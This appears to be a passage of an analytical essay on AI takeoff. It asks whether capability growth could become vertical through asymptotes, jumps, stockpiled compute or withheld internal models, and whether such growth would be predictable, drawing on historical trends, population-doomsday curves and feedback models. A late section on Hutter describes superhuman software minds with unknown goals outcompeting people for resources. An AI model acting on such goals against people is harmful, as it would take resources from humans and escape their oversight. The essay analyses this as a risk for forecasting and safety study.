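The calculation also assumes that every error is fatal, but an AI can check its work. If it learns to catch and repair nine mistakes out of ten, its reliability on each step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the 100-step task rises from one in 38,000 to more than one in three. So one modest skill, acquired between one model and the next, could carry AI over many thresholds at once. I think this is the most plausible way for a real jump to happen.

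### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such thresholds since 2022, when Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues described "emergent abilities" of language models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost no short sums right, while the larger ones got many right.

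Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no credit for a near miss. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the same models improved smoothly. The 100-step column of the table shows the same effect, with steps instead of digits.

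The reply is convincing about the underlying skill, but the jump is still real for the person using the model. Someone who needs the right total can't use an answer with four of its five digits correct. The partial-credit score does give advance notice, because it rises while the all-or-nothing score is still at zero.

In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, individual runs tended either to master the skill or to miss it. The share of runs that mastered it rose gradually with model size, but any one run could succeed or fail. A company that can afford only one full-size training run will see only one of those outcomes.

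In early 2026, whether Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to make a sudden jump depended on the success rate used to measure it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* defines METR's time horizon as how long a human expert would need for a task that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. The model drew attention because its horizon at a 50% success rate seemed to leap. In the discussion under the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, one reader pointed out that the model's 80% horizon lay almost exactly on a straight line through its predecessors. Another reported that some of METR's own staff suspected noise in the 50% figure. The two horizons had previously moved together, and nobody in the discussion could fully explain why they had diverged.

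### When the measure goes to infinity

A measure can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening to the thing it measures. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake.

Suppose a machine fails on 10% of its steps, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. At first it averages 10 steps between failures. After five months it averages 20, after nine months 100, and after ten months it never fails. These numbers match the steepest curve in the opening table, with months in place of years. The average number of steps between failures grows at a rate proportional to its own square and has a vertical asymptote at ten months, even though the success rate rises in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

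An asymptote in a capability score might come from the scale rather than from the AI, a distinction Ord borrows from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had singularities at the event horizon and at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the event horizon was an artefact of the coordinates, while the one at the centre was not.

METR's time horizon is a likely place for this to happen, because it behaves somewhat like a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that the AI does a certain kind of computer work with perfect reliability at any length. It might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or having new ideas, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power. Ord adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so there is little reason to think that a longer one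 would rapidly shorten the generation time. (In practice METR's longest tasks take people 16 hours, and METR warns against estimates beyond that.)

Some features of a growth curve stay the same when the scale changes. Taking the logarithm of a score turns an exponential into a straight line, but as Ord shows, a score that goes to infinity still does so on the logarithmic scale, and on the same date. Similarly, if capability skips from one level to another overnight, it will skip on any scale that ranks systems in the same order, though the gap may look bigger or smaller.

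It is therefore reasonable to check whether several measures change trend at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. A quirk of one scale is unlikely to explain acceleration in three measures, but all three show a change of slope rather than a sudden jump.

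### Resources that nobody was using

A jump could also come from a stockpile of something useful that has built up unused, because the first developer who learns how to exploit it could use all of it at once.

The usual example of a sudden jump is spare computing power. A company can copy a finished model onto every chip it owns, so the number of AI researchers could go from zero to millions in a day, as in Chan and colleagues' estimate. Research labour would jump, but those researchers would still need time to find improvements, so their work would make AI progress faster without a jump. Capability itself can jump only to the extent that a model does better with more computing power per problem, which a company with enough free chips can increase a hundredfold in an afternoon.

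Discovering an overlooked method has a similar effect, because it lets existing chips do more. There is good evidence that large gains of this kind were available. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (Cunningham and Rush, 2026), a note for METR, describes a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as quickly as possible. By one estimate, training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. If somebody had known all the tricks in 2019, training time would have fallen that far at once. Instead, the gains came through a long series of records over seven years, equivalent to halving the time every nine months. That is roughly what Christiano's argument would predict for a skill that many people are trying to improve.

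Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, comes closer to producing a sudden jump. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons doubled about every seven months on the old trend and about every three and a half months in 2024 and 2025. It attributes the faster pace to companies having used very little computing power on reinforcement learning before, which let them multiply that amount quickly without many more chips. After two years at the faster pace, horizons were about ten times as long as the old trend implied, or roughly two years ahead of it.

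So one of the biggest one-time gains in recent AI research was spread over two years. The post expected the boost to fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. At Anthropic, at least, progress had sped up further by October 2026. Another one-time gain may have begun as this one ended, or AI may have started to contribute the extra progress itself. METR's redacted evidence bears on which explanation is right.

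### Models that stay inside the company

The last route needs no unusual technology. Infrequent releases can make progress look as abrupt to the public as a breakthrough would, even if there was no jump inside the company. Suppose a company's best internal model doubles in capability every four months. If the company releases its best model once a year, each release is eight times as capable as the last. If it skips a year, the next release is 64 times as capable as the one before it.

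Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest of these can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A chart of public models therefore understates the capabilities of existing models by an unknown amount.

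Keeping a model internal also affects the pace of the work. On 1 August 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI had used "an internal version of Astra" to solve ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. After Astra became generally available about a month later, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, said it had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders couldn't use it. Liberty (2026) quotes him in *Living One Model Ahead* as saying that productivity rose so much that OpenAI moved some plans forward by six months. A company in that position can build its next model with tools that regulators, rivals and outside researchers have never tried.

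Frequent releases can also give a false impression of acceleration. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos only two months after that. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it felt like an acceleration but was too early to tell. More frequent releases might mean faster progress, or they might divide the same progress into smaller steps. METR avoids much of this problem by dating Anthropic's internal models from the day most employees could use them, but only a company can supply those dates.

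Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a laboratory may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require that the public have access to the model during the wait. Outsiders would then see smaller jumps in capability, but the requirement would also make public the models that, according to Mills, their developers are afraid to release.

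### How often other technologies have jumped

The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden jumps in historical trends, and its results give some idea of how common real jumps are. It collected about ninety suggestions, many from questions posted on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from ship size to the brightness of artificial light. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the rates of jumps they found are more like an upper limit than an average.

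The researchers measured each jump by how many years it put progress ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years, then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to mean much.

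In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) examined 38 trends for sudden jumps, measured by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years. There were 88 such jumps, but many stood out only because the data were patchy. Ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke with an established trend. Grace also considered what might have caused them.

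| Event | What jumped | Size in years | Likely cause or circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of ever taller pyramids |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | As above, after the first cable failed |
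| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A psychological weapon that nobody had wanted before |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | Over 100 | New design theory, very valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, critical mass, huge investment |
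| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Such a range requires enormous speed |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | New class of materials |

Several of these fit the routes already described. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but their speed could not count towards the Atlantic record until they could fly the whole way. The first flight across then added sixteen years of steady improvement to the record at once. Grace thinks an attentive observer could have predicted the missile's jump by watching rockets improve faster than aircraft. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun look more like cases of unused resources. Somebody could probably have built a gun like the Paris Gun earlier, but nobody wanted one that was so inaccurate and wore out its barrels so fast.

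The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the assumed trend. The size of British warships had been growing along something close to a hyperbola, with an asymptote in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the ship's jump is 11 or 13 years of progress instead of about 400. Ship size did not follow the curve to its asymptote. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and by Grace's estimate about forty years passed before anyone built a bigger ship.

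Clear jumps of more than a century accounted for about 14% of the progress in the average trend. Jumps were much more common in isolated features of a product, such as size, than in measures close to its real purpose. This mildly supports the idea that jumps occur where people have not been trying hard, though Grace left that question open. The two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, contained no jump of more than ten years.

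That offers limited reassurance, because a ten-year jump is a very high threshold in a field that moves so fast. When time horizons doubled every seven months, ten years of progress meant more than a 100,000-fold increase. At the later pace, a jump of only one year's progress would make horizons ten times as long overnight, but AI Impacts would not have counted it.

Grace also found that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 jump in superconductors, for example, they improved at more than ten times the earlier rate. If that pattern holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

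### Mathematics in 2026

The closest AI has come to a sudden jump so far is the run of mathematical results in the second half of 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. The previous record for a full year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. By AI Impacts' method, this is a jump of more than 33 years, since at least 34 years of progress took place in half a year.

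The number of solved problems certainly jumped, but it is much less clear that mathematical ability did. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 AI was solving extremely hard problems that only top experts were supposed to be able to solve. Epoch AI expected AI to solve previously unsolved problems next, and it did. AI improved very quickly, but it progressed through these levels of difficulty in order.

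A steady rise in AI ability would produce a sudden burst of solutions to open problems, because people have already solved the problems within their reach and many of the rest lie just beyond it. If the best mathematicians score 100 for ability, open problems require scores from 100 to 150, and AI gains five points a month, then AI would solve no open problems until it reached 100 and would solve them all over the next ten months.

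OpenAI's results fit this account. On 6 October the company released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 to its system. A system that had jumped far beyond the whole range should have solved most of them, but this one solved 9%. Skill at finding counterexamples does not explain the burst either, since only 21% of the results were counterexamples.

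Unused resources also contributed. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000, so once a model was good enough, trying thousands of problems was cheap. Much of the necessary mathematics also already existed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite tricks, from two earlier papers, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

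Release timing then concentrated the results into single days. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) notes that the 372 results came from an unreleased internal model. Mathematicians saw them all at once, regardless of how quickly OpenAI had found them.

The best evidence for a real leap is how surprised the specialists were. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. One of the October papers proved that none lie beyond a certain distance from it, the first result of its kind. Tim Santens, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had thought of such a theorem as "complete science fiction". The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. But their surprise is odd evidence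 for a jump, because mathematicians had expected to go from almost nothing to a complete proof, and instead a weaker result came first. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, produced the full proof about six weeks later, on 20 November.

Other fields offer a further test, since a jump in general ability should show up in many of them. Little of this was visible in the middle of the year. In June, Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found no sign that research papers contained more results than before. In August, Cunningham and Rush compared public records in three areas and found three different patterns:

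- **Software vulnerabilities.** Discovery had accelerated sharply. The encryption library OpenSSL, for example, disclosed 39 by early August, against six in all of 2025.
- **Mathematics.** Discovery had probably accelerated, though this was hard to measure. AI had helped to solve three problems, one of them only in part, from the well-known lists they checked.
- **Optimisation.** Across seven series, including chess programs, file compression and the training contest, there was no clear acceleration.

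The same models were available for all three, so the differences must come largely from the fields. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, that AI may be better suited to some problems than others, that some records are poor, or that some discoveries are secret. The supply of targets probably matters too. Old software has many undiscovered flaws, and mathematics had many open problems, but people have already worked for years to improve the record for a much-contested training task. These supplies shrink as they are used. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that AI is mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion".

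A surge in discoveries also doesn't necessarily bring an equal surge in consequences. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities in one database grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10%. Attackers often exploit vulnerabilities months or years after their discovery, so the gap may narrow.

The flat optimisation records matter most for an intelligence explosion, because making an algorithm more efficient is much closer to AI research than proving a theorem is. They are evidence against a jump in algorithmic efficiency, at least up to August. But they cover only published results, and Cunningham and Rush think it quite plausible that AI companies are finding efficiencies at a growing rate and keeping them private. If so, the public records could stay flat through a large acceleration, and outsiders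 would learn of it only when the next model came out.

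## Whether vertical growth would be unpredictable

Many people who expect a vertical takeoff also expect an unpredictable one, often because they assume that the first brings the second. Logic alone doesn't connect them, as the timed demolition of a chimney showed. An argument that connects the two for AI needs further premises, and writers on takeoff have supplied three:

1. A steep climb leaves little time between a clear warning and the outcome.
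2. Near a vertical asymptote, small errors in a forecast grow into large ones.
3. A lesser mind cannot foresee the choices of a greater one.

### What each premise could show

The premise about time concerns how much forecasters can learn during takeoff. Suppose AI developers produce a new generation of systems every month. If takeoff lasts ten years, forecasters can check their predictions against 120 generations, but if it lasts ten weeks, they can check against only two. In the shorter takeoff, mistakes about the path go uncorrected, and nobody has time to study the intermediate systems for hints about the aftermath. But a shortage of observations hurts only forecasters who depend on them. Engineers who demolish a chimney, for example, can predict how it will fall before it starts to.

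How much warning people get also depends on the shape of the curve. In one of Ord's examples, capability A grows at a rate of e^A. If it starts at 1, it is still below 8 when 99.9% of the time to the asymptote has passed, whereas a curve that grows at a rate of A² has reached 1,000. Someone who tracked only the level of the first curve would see it rise less than eightfold in that time, then grow without limit in the remaining 0.1%. But anyone who knew the equation could have calculated the date of the asymptote at the start.

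The premise about errors concerns the path of takeoff, and the premise about minds mainly concerns the aftermath. None of the three premises has much bearing on the onset, because when takeoff begins, the curve isn't steep yet, any asymptote is still some way off, and people still do much of the research. If the onset is hard to foresee, it must be for some other reason.

### A forecast of infinity, to the day

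World population supplies the best-known case of a singular curve with a date attached. In most animal populations, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food and space. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might be different. Because they can communicate and cooperate, a larger population might improve its own living conditions and so grow faster. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve based on this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

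N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, population doubles almost exactly each time the number of years left halves. In the power-law equation for AI capability, this corresponds to an r of about 2. The curve missed the 24 estimates by about 7% on average, and the fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. The date in the paper's title was Friday, 13 November 2026. The population biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that this precision was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

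If the curve had been right, the date would have become easier to predict as it approached. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have predicted it to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30, and by 1960 the error was about ten years. Each error is roughly a seventh to a quarter of the time that remained until doomsday.

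So the premise about errors holds for the level of the curve but not for the date of its asymptote. If a curve with an r of 1.2 has its asymptote one month earlier than a forecaster expects, the forecast level is too low by a factor of about 1.5 a year before the expected date, and by a factor of 32 two months before it. The error in the date is one month in both cases.

### How population left the curve

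The next table compares the population given by the formula, in billions, with the estimates in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 |

For three decades, world population was slightly ahead of the formula. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts it still ahead in 1994, about halfway between the paper's publication and the doomsday date it predicted, while Roodman's figures show it level with the formula by then. Population then quickly fell behind. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the formula implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

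The slowdown appeared in the population's growth rate much earlier than in its size. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula implied only about 1.7%. By the mid-1970s it had dropped below the formula's rate, which kept rising. A forecaster who compared only the population's size with the curve would have missed the slowdown for almost twenty more years, because the population had moved ahead of the curve in the 1960s.

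The slowdown came from families having fewer children. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing this. That is a little unfair, because the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

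The predicted doomsday date passed three weeks ago with a little over eight billion people alive. The equation easily produced a date and a margin of error, so its failure doesn't show that singular growth is hard to date. But the margin accounted only for scatter in the data and assumed that the curve would continue. Even if doomsday were due at the late end of the margin, in 2032, the same formula would put today's population at about 33 billion.

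No real population can become infinite, so the curve had to stop fitting at some point, but nothing in the equation indicated when. Growth began to slow 58 years before the date, when doublings still took more than thirty years and the world was far from running out of room. Similarly, even if forecasters find a singular curve that fits AI progress for now, they can't use its equation to work out when it will stop fitting.

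One failed forecast also doesn't show that AI progress will level off as population growth did. Population growth depended on hundreds of millions of families, whose choices changed over decades. A few companies make most of the decisions about frontier AI, and they might change course much faster or have strong reasons not to.

### How the date depends on the exponent

The exponent for population growth was clear and could be estimated to within about 1% from 2,000 years of data, but the exponent for AI research is unclear. A small error in it can affect the forecast more than anything else.

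Suppose that capability starts at 1 and initially grows by 0.7 a year. The power-law equation puts the asymptote at

t\* = 1 / (0.7 × (r − 1))

The date of the asymptote therefore depends on how far r is above 1. It comes after about seven years if r is 1.2 and after about fourteen if r is 1.1. If r is exactly 1, there is no asymptote. The table shows capability over time.

| Exponent r | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Asymptote |
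|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.13 | 15 | 412 | 312 million | Year 7.1 |
| 1.1 | 2.07 | 11 | 74 | 840 | Year 14.3 |
| 1.0 | 2.01 | 8 | 33 | 134 | Never |

After one year, the three levels are within 6% of one another. Measurements as noisy as the historical population estimates could not reliably distinguish them, even though the steepest curve becomes vertical six years later and another never does. By year 3 the gap is easy to see, which in this example is still four years before the steepest curve becomes vertical.

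Errors in the other measurements change the predicted date of the asymptote much less than errors in the exponent, r. With a measured r of 1.2, the predicted date is year 7. If the measured starting level is 10% too high, the true date is about two months later. If the measured overall pace of progress is 10% too high, the true date is about ten months later. If the measured exponent is 10% too high, r is really 1.08 and the asymptote moves to nearly year 18.

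The same sensitivity affects Chan and colleagues' warning that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. They used an exponent of 1.39. With their other figures unchanged, reaching that speed would take 31 months with an exponent of 1.2 and five years with 1.1. All of these are fast by the standards of most institutions, but a government would prepare differently for 17 months than for five years.

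This is the strongest argument for linking vertical growth to unpredictability, but it applies mainly when r might be close to 1, the border between growth with an asymptote and growth without one. When r is well above 1, growth is more explosive but the date is much less uncertain. For example, changing r from 2.0 to 2.1 moves the date by less than seven weeks. Ord adds that small fluctuations in the pace of progress move the date but usually don't change the type of growth.

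Forecasting errors also compound when growth has no asymptote. In the bottom row of the table, a forecaster who underestimated the growth rate by 10% would be off by 39% after seven years. The AI Futures Project's forecasters missed the acceleration of late 2026 by a wide margin, even though capability was rising continuously.

### Adding random shocks

Plagues, wars and lucky inventions also disturb real growth. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) includes such shocks in a model of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, the growth rate tends to rise with the size of the economy, and random shocks continually raise or lower it. The fitted exponent is about 1.55, so the model has an asymptote.

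To find out how much the shocks matter, Roodman simulated alternative histories that all began with the world economy of 10,000 BCE. Of twenty simulations, one went to infinity by 3000 BCE, while others had not done so by 5000 CE. A run of bad shocks early on could delay all later growth by thousands of years. Simulations that began in 2019 varied far less, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way.

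As with Charlemagne and Napoleon, the forecast becomes more precise as the date gets closer. But the 16-year range doesn't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong, and it applies to only one version of the data. Roodman fitted the model to four versions, with and without rough estimates for earlier prehistory, and with post-1950 figures taken either every year or about every ten years. The median dates were 2041, 2047, 2060 and 2073, a span of 32 years, which is as wide as the 95% range around the preferred date.

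The predicted date has also moved later. With data only up to 2000, the preferred version of the model gave a median date of 2031 for reaching infinity. Adding another 19 years of data moved the median to 2047, because the economy had grown more slowly than the model implied. The predicted date was therefore only about three years closer in 2019 than it had been in 2000.

Population forecasts show the same effect. On a power-law curve, the time left is 1 divided by the product of r − 1 and the current growth rate. With von Foerster's exponent, this formula puts doomsday in about 2015 if it uses the peak growth rate of 1968, and in about 2110 if it uses the growth rate of 2019. A predicted date that keeps moving later is a good sign that growth has left the curve, and forecasters could watch for the same thing in AI.

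In Roodman's model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, and concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could boom or collapse. Roodman's technical paper includes a simulation without random shocks in which growth also uses up natural resources. Output climbs towards infinity, then falls to zero when the resources run out. The climb looks much the same whether or not a collapse follows, so even a curve that fits the data well doesn't show what happens afterwards.

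### An onset that nobody notices

Takeoff can also be hard to foresee without being vertical. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains how, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infectious diseases. An epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person on average. Burtsev's number does the same job for improvements in AI:

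R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* measures how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of further research. χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) measures how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a one-point gain could make research 10% more productive, 60% of that benefit survives, and the next point is 5% harder to find. Then R is 0.6 × 10 / 5 = 1.2.

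The effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1, and fades when R is below 1. This threshold is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived for self-sustaining acceleration. Burtsev's model also includes a delay before each improvement helps with further research. If that delay can't shrink towards zero, Ord's theorem on generation times rules out a vertical asymptote, however large R becomes.

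If the onset is defined, as seems natural, as the moment when R passes 1, it might be invisible. Suppose that progress makes research harder at a rate of 40% a year, and that an improvement takes six months to feed back. A small extra lead would then shrink by about 1.7% a year if R is 0.95, and grow by about 1.7% a year, doubling in 42 years, if R is 1.05. The system would have gone from damping improvements to amplifying them, but no benchmark would show the difference. At an R of 2, the lead would double in 2.4 years, but that would be after the onset.

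For the same reason, Burtsev calls rapid growth "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" that R is above 1. A system just above the threshold may amplify improvements very slowly, and money, chips and staff can produce rapid growth with little or no feedback. Burtsev illustrates this with scenarios that use assumed inputs. The table gives the years until AI reaches the "human-level" and "superintelligence" marks on the model's scale.

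| Scenario | Human-level | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 96 |
| Feedback, R always below 1 | 21 | 74 |
| R slightly above 1 for a while | 13 | 25 |
| Stronger feedback, then fading | 8 | 11 |
| Very strong feedback | 4.5 | 5 |

Even feedback that never reaches the threshold makes superintelligence arrive 22 years sooner. In the third scenario, R peaks about 6% above 1 and falls back below 1 before AI reaches the human level, so the self-amplifying period ends before most people would start looking for it. If baseline research were ten times as productive, the scenario with no feedback would reach the human level in 2.4 years, sooner than the scenario with the strongest feedback does at the original productivity.

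A single company might also be unable to tell that the threshold had been crossed. Suppose that two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and that each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Together they have an R of 1.1, which is above the threshold, but each could measure its own feedback perfectly and conclude that it was below.

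This explains an unforeseen onset better than any of the three premises about steep growth, because it works when growth is still slow. The onset may still be foreseeable in principle, though. Burtsev recommends measuring the parts of R directly, such as how much each gain in AI ability raises later research productivity and how much of it reaches the next system. These measurements might reveal a change before the most visible acceleration, but nobody has yet measured the parts well enough to determine R's current value.

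### Greater minds at any speed

Vinge's argument that the aftermath is unknowable rests on intelligence, so it would still apply if superhuman minds took a century to arrive.

One advantage of a slow takeoff is that people could study AI slightly more capable than themselves before encountering much more capable AI. How much this would teach them about the later systems depends on whether those systems resembled the earlier ones.

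Speed alone can still be a problem, even if the minds are no better than ours. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines outsiders trying to follow a society of software minds. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. If the society ran a thousand times faster than ours, a historian who took a day to study each of its days would be 999 of its years behind after one of ours.

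Hutter expects outsiders to lose track of the details, but thinks they could go on monitoring coarse statistical properties for longer, and that some general aspects of the future may be predictable. Similarly, physicists can calculate a gas's pressure without tracking individual molecules, and historians can explain why an empire fell while leaving out nearly everything that happened.

### Outcomes without moves

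*Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky's 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses Deep Blue as an example. Deep Blue's individual moves were hard to predict, but the results of its games were much easier to predict. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99% of the available points in their games.

To predict the result, a spectator needs to know only what the stronger player is trying to achieve and how much better that player is at it than the opponent. Confidence about the result naturally goes with being unable to foresee the moves, because an opponent who could predict every move would have a good chance of winning.

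The same approach works for technology. For decades, forecasters predicted the number of transistors on a chip without knowing which inventions would make the increase possible. If AI takes over the research, people may understand fewer of the inventions, but they could still measure how quickly capability rises. So the path of takeoff isn't necessarily unpredictable just because a greater mind's ideas are hard to foresee.

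The aftermath, as Yudkowsky argued, depends mainly on what the AI is trying to achieve. Deep Blue's goal was known because its engineers built it to win at chess. Developers of modern AI train their systems rather than writing goals into them, and they cannot yet reliably tell what a system will aim for in situations unlike its training. Hutter's forecast depends on an assumption about such goals. He assumes that software minds will want more computing power, and infers that if they pursue it by turning ever more matter into computers, people will have to compete with these more capable minds for resources, and will lose. He can infer this without knowing the minds' plans, but he could be quite wrong if they wanted something else.

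More capability can make the future either easier or harder to predict. If people know an AI's goals, they can be more confident that it will achieve them as it becomes more capable. If they don't, more capability widens the range of things that could happen, because a very strong AI with strange goals might change the world much more than a weak one would.

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky found a conflict between strong claims about the singularity that also arises between vertical and unpredictable takeoff. One strong claim is that AI will surge upward and become superintelligent before it reaches physical limits. Another, which he traced to Vinge, is that the future after smarter-than-human minds appear is "absolutely unpredictable". These claims can't both be right, because the first is a prediction about that future.

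The modest versions of these claims are compatible. Someone might think that smarter minds could make themselves smarter still, and that a world with such minds would be far stranger than most science fiction. That person can expect a fast takeoff with a strange aftermath and still try to forecast how fast the takeoff will be and who will benefit.

### How the senses connect

Unpredictability can also make growth vertical, because progress is more likely to outpace the response if people don't see it coming and start late. In the opening example, people who start work on a safeguard when the capability index passes 80 finish six weeks early. If they don't notice the growth until the index passes 100, they finish six weeks late, even though the work and the growth curve are the same.

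If people don't foresee when a takeoff will start, it can outpace their response even if they could have managed it with warning. The surprise doesn't make the growth curve steeper, nor does it create an asymptote or a jump, which depend on how the technology develops.

The next table covers the direction that people more often assume, from each sense of "vertical" to each kind of unpredictability.

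| If takeoff has… | Onset unpredictable? | Path unpredictable? | Aftermath unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vertical asymptote | Independent: the shape of the later climb doesn't determine when it starts | Likelier if the exponent may be close to 1; a known curve gives an exact date | Likelier: the equation must fail before the date, so it can't describe what follows |
| A jump | Likelier if takeoff begins with the jump, since the trend gives no warning | Implied for anyone who relies on the earlier trend; someone who knows the cause may foresee it | Likelier: people have no intermediate systems to study |
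| Progress that outpaces response | Independent: people can foresee a start that they are too slow to act on | Likelier: forecasters have less time to correct mistakes, though a steady doubling time is easy to extrapolate | Likelier: people have less time to learn, but unknown goals cause the same problem at any speed |
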